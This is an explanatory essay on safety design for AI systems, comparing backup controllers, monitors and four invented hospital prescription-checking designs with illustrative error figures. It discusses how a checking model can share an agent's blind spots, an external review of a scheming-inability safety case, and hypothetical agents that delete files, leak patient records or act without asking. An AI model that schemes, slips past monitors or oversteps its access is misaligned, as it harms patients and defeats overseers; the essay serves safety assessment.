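Control engineers have an older way to use a complex controller without proving that it is safe. The complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A much simpler one, which engineers can analyse fully, takes over before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not return it to safety.

In the tank, the backup could be a separate thermometer and a switch that closes the inlet valve at 74°C. Suppose engineers have found that the chemicals already inside can heat the tank by at most 6 degrees after the valve closes, even with no cooling. The tank then stays within 80°C whether the overheating comes from warm water, scaled pipes or a bad plan. The backup doesn't need a model of any of these causes, as long as the thermometer and valve work and the figure for the extra heating is correct. On the hot day, the valve would close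 and the plant would lose some production.

Rueß and Burton express the same idea for a car with automatic emergency braking. Let *S* be the set of states from which the car can still avoid an accident, and *EB*(*S*) the states that emergency braking can lead to from there. Braking is safe if

*EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*,

which means that a car that starts braking in a safe state always ends up in another safe state. Engineers can try to prove this without analysing whoever, or whatever, was driving.

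Dalrymple and colleagues include a backup system in their design for a self-driving car. The main system follows a full driving rulebook, while the backup has a shorter specification and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. Monitors check whether the main system's assumptions still hold and switch to the backup early if they don't. Lu and Bengio propose something similar for AI agents. Several checks would assess an important action before the agent takes it, and one of them might be a Predictor trained to have no goals. The surrounding software could then allow the action, ask for a new plan, refer the action to a person or trigger a safe fallback.

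Automatic braking has a good record even without a complete proof. LeCun told Manyika that these systems, which use neural networks to recognise obstacles, have reduced frontal collisions in Europe by 40%. But although the braking controller may be simple, the decision to brake depends on complex perception, which can fail. Rueß and Burton note that a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection and that braking at the wrong moment can itself cause severe harm.

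A backup also needs a safe state to return to. A tank can stop filling and a car can usually stop moving, but a general AI agent that stops may leave a job half done, and some actions cannot be reversed. A backup could restore files a coding agent had deleted if somebody had kept a copy, but it could not recall customer records the agent had already sent to a stranger.

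## A worked assessment of four designs for one job

Choosing between these protections usually means comparing whole designs for a particular job. Suppose a hospital wants software to check prescriptions for drug interactions, in which one medicine makes another dangerous. Some common antibiotics, for example, strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin enough to cause serious bleeding.

The hospital and its figures are invented, but the job is realistic. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed 91 prescribing-error scenarios with and without a language model's help. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study in which a model and human reviewers together detected significantly more errors than either did alone.

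The hospital is considering four designs:

- Design A is a general agent that reads the patient's record and can change the prescription. A second model checks each change before it takes effect.
- Design B uses the same general model without tools. It displays an answer, and a pharmacist decides what to do.
- Design C is a narrow model trained from scratch on medicines and their known interactions. It rates the danger of a combination and produces nothing else. It covers 80% of queries, and staff handle the rest by hand.
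- Design D is the same as B, except that the developer filtered dangerous chemistry, such as how to make nerve agents, out of the training data.

### Filling in a worksheet

Chemical plants in New Jersey record their reviews on worksheets, and a hospital can use the same layout. The State of New Jersey's *Inherently Safer Design Analysis Approaches* includes completed samples. Each row lists a hazard, its consequences, the existing safeguards, scores for severity and likelihood, ways to remove the hazard, and whether they are feasible.

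Each recommendation in the samples also has a grade. In one sample, water can enter the feed to a reactor and might cause a runaway reaction. Taking the feed from a tank that contains no water is a "first order" change because it avoids the hazard. Cutting the number of water connections from three to one is "second order" because it only makes the hazard less likely. Telling operators to check the valves is procedural, and water can still get in if they forget.

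One row of the hospital's worksheet might read "the system enters a wrong dose in a patient's record". The existing safeguard in A is the second model. Removing the connection to the record is a first-order change that turns A into B. A second-order change would let the agent put a prescription on hold but not alter the drug or the dose. A mistaken hold could still harm a patient who needs insulin, but it could not create an overdose. None of the four designs includes this option, and finding such options is one purpose of the worksheet.

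Hendershot described a similar device at a New Jersey workshop in 2008. A small tank holds just enough of an ingredient for one batch, so an operator would have to fill and empty it many times to overload the reactor. The reaction is as dangerous as before, but this mistake is much harder to make. Hendershot noted that the term "inherent" is more controversial when applied to a reduction in likelihood than to a reduction in the hazard itself.

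The choice of reviewers also affects what a review finds. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Guidance for Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act (TCPA) Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Review* (2012) requires experts in fields such as chemistry, design and maintenance, and strongly recommends including an operator. The hospital's team should include a pharmacist who will use the system every day, someone who maintains the patient records, and someone who understands the model.

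### Hazards and designs

| Hazard | A: agent with automatic check | B: no tools | C: narrow model | D: B with filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer leads to harm | Active: second model | Procedural: pharmacist | Procedural: pharmacist | Same as B |
| The system wrongly changes a prescription | Active: second model | Inherent: no connection to the record | Inherent: no connection to the record | Same as B |
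| The system sends patients' records outside | Active: access controls | Inherent: no means of sending | Inherent: no means of sending | Same as B |
| The system plans and acts outside its job | Active: second model and access controls | Inherent for direct action only | Inherent: lacks the abilities | Same as B |
| A user learns how to make a poison | Active: refusals | Active: refusals | Inherent: only rates combinations | Inherent reduction: much of the knowledge is missing |

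The third row needs a qualification. B cannot send a record anywhere, but if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital's own software sends patient details there with every query. Running the model inside the hospital would avoid this.

The comparison is fair only if it includes the people who work with each design. B needs someone to enter corrections, and C shifts part of the burden to the staff who must handle the queries it does not cover. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) gives a similar example from the chemical industry, in which a waterworks that replaces chlorine with bleach may move some of the risk to the bleach factory.

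D could introduce a hazard of its own. Nerve agents and several Alzheimer's drugs act on the same enzyme, so a crude filter might remove text that the model needs to recognise interactions with those drugs. D mainly benefits people outside the hospital whom a poisoner might attack, and the benefit is small if the poisoner can ask another model the same question.

The worst case is much more severe for A than for the other designs. If the second model failed, A could alter every prescription it can open, and a faulty update could cause this overnight. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give two examples of ordinary software that did great damage through this kind of access. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders within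 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million.

These examples also help with the seventh question. Someone might argue that A is safe because the hospital's ordinary controls would stop a bad change in time. Both companies could have used the same argument to approve their software, so the hospital would need further evidence. With B, C or D, a wrong answer causes harm only if a person acts on it, which limits how quickly harm can spread.

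### One hazard in numbers

The first row of the table, a wrong answer that leads to harm, applies to all four designs. Suppose the hospital has a million queries a year. All the rates below are illustrative.

| Design and assumption | Errors a year | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the second model's failures are independent | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| A, if both models share a blind spot | 100 | 57 | About 43 |
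| B, with attentive pharmacists | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B, with pharmacists who trust it too much | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| C, with attentive pharmacists | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| D | Same as B | Same as B | Same as B |

B makes one error in 10,000 queries, or 100 a year. Pharmacists who catch 90% of these errors miss 10. People tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a system. If the catch rate falls to 70%, the pharmacists miss 30.

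A makes the same 100 errors because it uses the same model. Its automatic check catches 95%, which leaves five. But suppose the check shares the agent's blind spot on 40 of the errors. All 40 get through, along with 5% of the other 60, for a total of 43. If *s* is the number of shared errors, the total is

*s* + 0.05 × (100 − *s*) = 5 + 0.95*s*.

Six shared errors are enough to make A worse than B with attentive pharmacists, and 27 make it worse than B with trusting ones. A can therefore come first or last, depending on the number of shared errors, which the hospital has not measured. To estimate it, the hospital should test the second model on mistakes the agent has made. The second model might catch 95% of mistakes invented by testers and still miss the errors it shares with the agent.

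C covers 800,000 queries and makes one error in every 20,000, or 40 errors. Staff answer the other 200,000 by hand and make one error in every 5,000, which is another 40. A second person checks all the answers and catches 90% of the 80 errors, so eight get through. If the second person checks only C's answers, four of C's errors and all 40 staff errors get through, for a total of 44.

C may appear more accurate than B because its queries are easier. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* compared five general models on questions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The models detected simple errors well, such as the wrong form of a medicine, but often missed errors in complex prescriptions for children and cancer patients. Suppose 60 of B's 100 errors are in the 20% of queries that C does not cover. B then makes 40 errors on the other 800,000 queries, the same number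 as C. The overall difference of 20 errors would come entirely from sending the difficult queries to staff, which the hospital could also do with B.

Those staff cost money. If handling a query by hand takes five minutes longer than reviewing an answer, 200,000 queries add about 16,700 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time pharmacists.

D has the same results as B because filtering removes a different hazard. This assumes the filter does not also remove ordinary pharmacology. If the filter raised the error rate to one in 8,000, D would make 125 errors, and attentive pharmacists would miss 12 or 13.

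New Jersey's scoring system would hide most of these differences. Its highest likelihood category covers anything that could happen at least once a year. If a missed interaction can cause a major injury or death, all four designs receive the top risk score, whether five errors get through or 43. The matrix helps a team decide which hazards to study first, but the team needs the underlying numbers to choose a design.

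On these figures, C with a second check is the best choice if the hospital can afford the staff. Its total is close to the lowest, and it cannot change a prescription or plan. B is reasonable if the hospital measures its pharmacists' catch rate. The case for A depends on evidence that the second model does not share the agent's blind spots, and even with good evidence, A's worst case would still be severe.

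### Three later changes

The assessment covers the designs as they stand on one day. AI developers increasingly record such arguments in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers are supposed to maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired.

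*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al.) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument was meant to cover immediate successors within four months, but it set no measurable limit. Meanwhile, the company would be working to improve planning and other useful abilities that could undermine the argument. The reviewers wanted a safety case to state what would trigger a new assessment and what conditions would make the case invalid. Three changes to the hospital's system show why this is needed.

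**B gains write access.** Pharmacists are tired of copying corrections into the record, so an engineer lets the model enter them. B is now A without the automatic check. If a pharmacist still has to approve each entry, 10 to 30 errors get through, as before. If the model writes first and the pharmacist reviews later, all 100 wrong entries reach the record, and some patients may take the medicine before anyone corrects the entry.

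The change could also alter the system's legal status. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 US law excludes some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not rely primarily on the software. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. The condition is harder to meet when a model enters its own corrections, so an American hospital should ask its lawyers before making the change.

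**A looped model replaces B's base model.** B still has no tools, so it cannot change a prescription. But the old error rate no longer applies, and the pharmacists' catch rate may not either. They judge an answer partly by the reasons the model writes, and extra loops can hide more of its reasoning. Suppose the new model makes 50 errors a year, but pharmacists catch 70% of them instead of 90%. Then 15 errors get through instead of 10, even though the new model makes half as many errors as the old one.

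To be 95% confident that the new model makes fewer than one error in 10,000 queries, the hospital would need about 30,000 consecutive test queries without an error, or 11 days of ordinary use. If the model in D is replaced in the same way, the claim about dangerous chemistry also lapses, unless the supplier filtered the new model's training data.

**The hospital connects C to a general agent.** C has not changed and still cannot plan. Lu and Bengio note that an assessed system can become a component of a larger one, which needs its own assessment. The larger system here includes an agent that can misread C's rating, ignore it or act on it without asking anyone.

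The agent might also start answering the 200,000 queries that C does not cover. If 60 of B's errors are in those difficult queries, as in the earlier calculation, the agent would make 60 errors where staff made 40. An estimate based on B's average error rate would be only 20, which would make the agent look better than the staff. The hospital would need to measure the agent's error rate on these queries before letting it replace the staff.

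### Recording what each change cancels

A useful record lists these changes before anyone makes them:

| Change | Claims it cancels | Claims that still hold | People to tell beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gains write access | The system cannot change a prescription; a person acts on every answer | The model's error rate, if it receives the same queries | Pharmacists, ward staff, clinical safety officer, lawyers |
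| A looped model replaces B's base model | The error rate; the catch rate; D's lack of dangerous chemistry | The system cannot change a prescription | Pharmacists, clinical safety officer, anyone who monitors the model's reasoning |
| C is connected to a general agent | The system cannot plan or act outside its job; staff handle the remaining queries | C itself cannot plan | The staff who handled those queries, security team, clinical safety officer |

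Each entry also needs a date, the model version and the name of the person who can authorise the change. ELFT (2022), the clinical IT safety policy of an NHS trust in east London, gives each clinical system a change control board, which must include the clinical safety officer and reviews the system's configuration, safety case and hazard log. Under this policy, the engineer who added write access to B would have had to explain the change to someone responsible for patients' safety. The national rules may change, since NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* announced a consultation on them that closed in September 2026.

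The hospital also depends on its supplier for news about the model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes a voluntary code that helps developers comply with EU law. The code's safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists new tools, new integrations and further training among the reasons to update a model's safety report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. It must add a dated changelog entry and give the EU's AI Office access to the new report within five business days. The developer is also supposed to give the office information relevant to its safeguards, such as the model's chain of thought becoming harder to read. These notices go to the regulator, so the hospital should write its own notice period into the supplier's contract.

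Pharmacists can come to trust the software more over a year even if nobody edits it, and the number of missed errors could triple from 10 to 30. The hospital could detect this by placing 200 known errors in a monthly training exercise, away from real patients. If pharmacists caught 180 in January and 140 in December, their catch rate would have fallen from the one in the first assumption about B to the one in the second. They might be more alert during an exercise than during ordinary work, so the true catch rate could be lower.

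New Jersey plants face a slower version of this problem. In its guidance, the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection tells them to confirm during each update that earlier safeguards still exist, and to consider the combined effect of controlled and uncontrolled changes. They need to update their reviews only every five years, which is far too slow for software that a supplier can replace in an afternoon. Continuous updating is also difficult, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of an overload of evidence and a lack of common standards and tools. A practical compromise for a hospital is a short list of changes that require a new assessment.

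### Common mistakes in these reports

The easiest mistake to find is calling an alarm an inherent feature. A sample report in New Jersey's guidance lists chlorine detectors, alarms and an automatic shutdown as inherently safer technologies already in place. It also lists bulletproof glass, which is a passive device, and Hendershot noted that people often confuse passive devices with inherent safety. A reader can check each item by asking whether the hazard would remain if it failed. The hospital would make this mistake if it called A inherently safer because a second model reviews every change.

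Reports also describe reducing a hazard as eliminating it. One New Jersey worksheet recommends replacing a 6-inch pipe with a 4-inch one, and a note calls this a first-order change that eliminated a hazardous condition, but the narrower pipe still holds about 44% as much flammable material per metre. The note discusses tanks, so it seems to have come from another row. It would be a similar mistake to write that D "knows no dangerous chemistry" when the filter has removed only most of it.

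Counting safeguards can make a review look more successful than it was. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022) covers 91 reports, in which 37 facilities adopted or scheduled 118 measures. Many were detectors, alarms or automatic shutdowns, and no facility completely stopped using a hazardous substance as a direct result of its review. There may have been few easy substitutions left to make, but the total is still a poor measure of how much hazard remains. A list of 20 safeguards in the hospital's report would have the same weakness.

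Sometimes the reader cannot tell what system the report covers. Barrett and colleagues did not know whether Google DeepMind's claim applied to the model alone or also to its scaffold, memory and tools. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The strength of the claim also varied, from "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract to "could not" in the diagram. A report probably leaves its system unclear if it refers to "the model" throughout without giving a version or listing what the model is connected to.

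Teams may also reject an alternative on a hunch. In New Jersey's sample report, the company considers smaller chlorine cylinders but rejects them because "it was felt" that changing them often would increase the risk. The guidance then says the company must compare the likelihood and consequences of both options. If the hospital rejects C because staff could not cope, its report should give the 16,700 hours and explain how the team estimated them.

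The last mistake is to assume that people will catch the system's errors. Google DeepMind's argument relied partly on the idea that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues objected that AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can review and can all fail in the same way. A typical sign of this mistake is a round catch rate that nobody has measured, such as the hospital's 90%.
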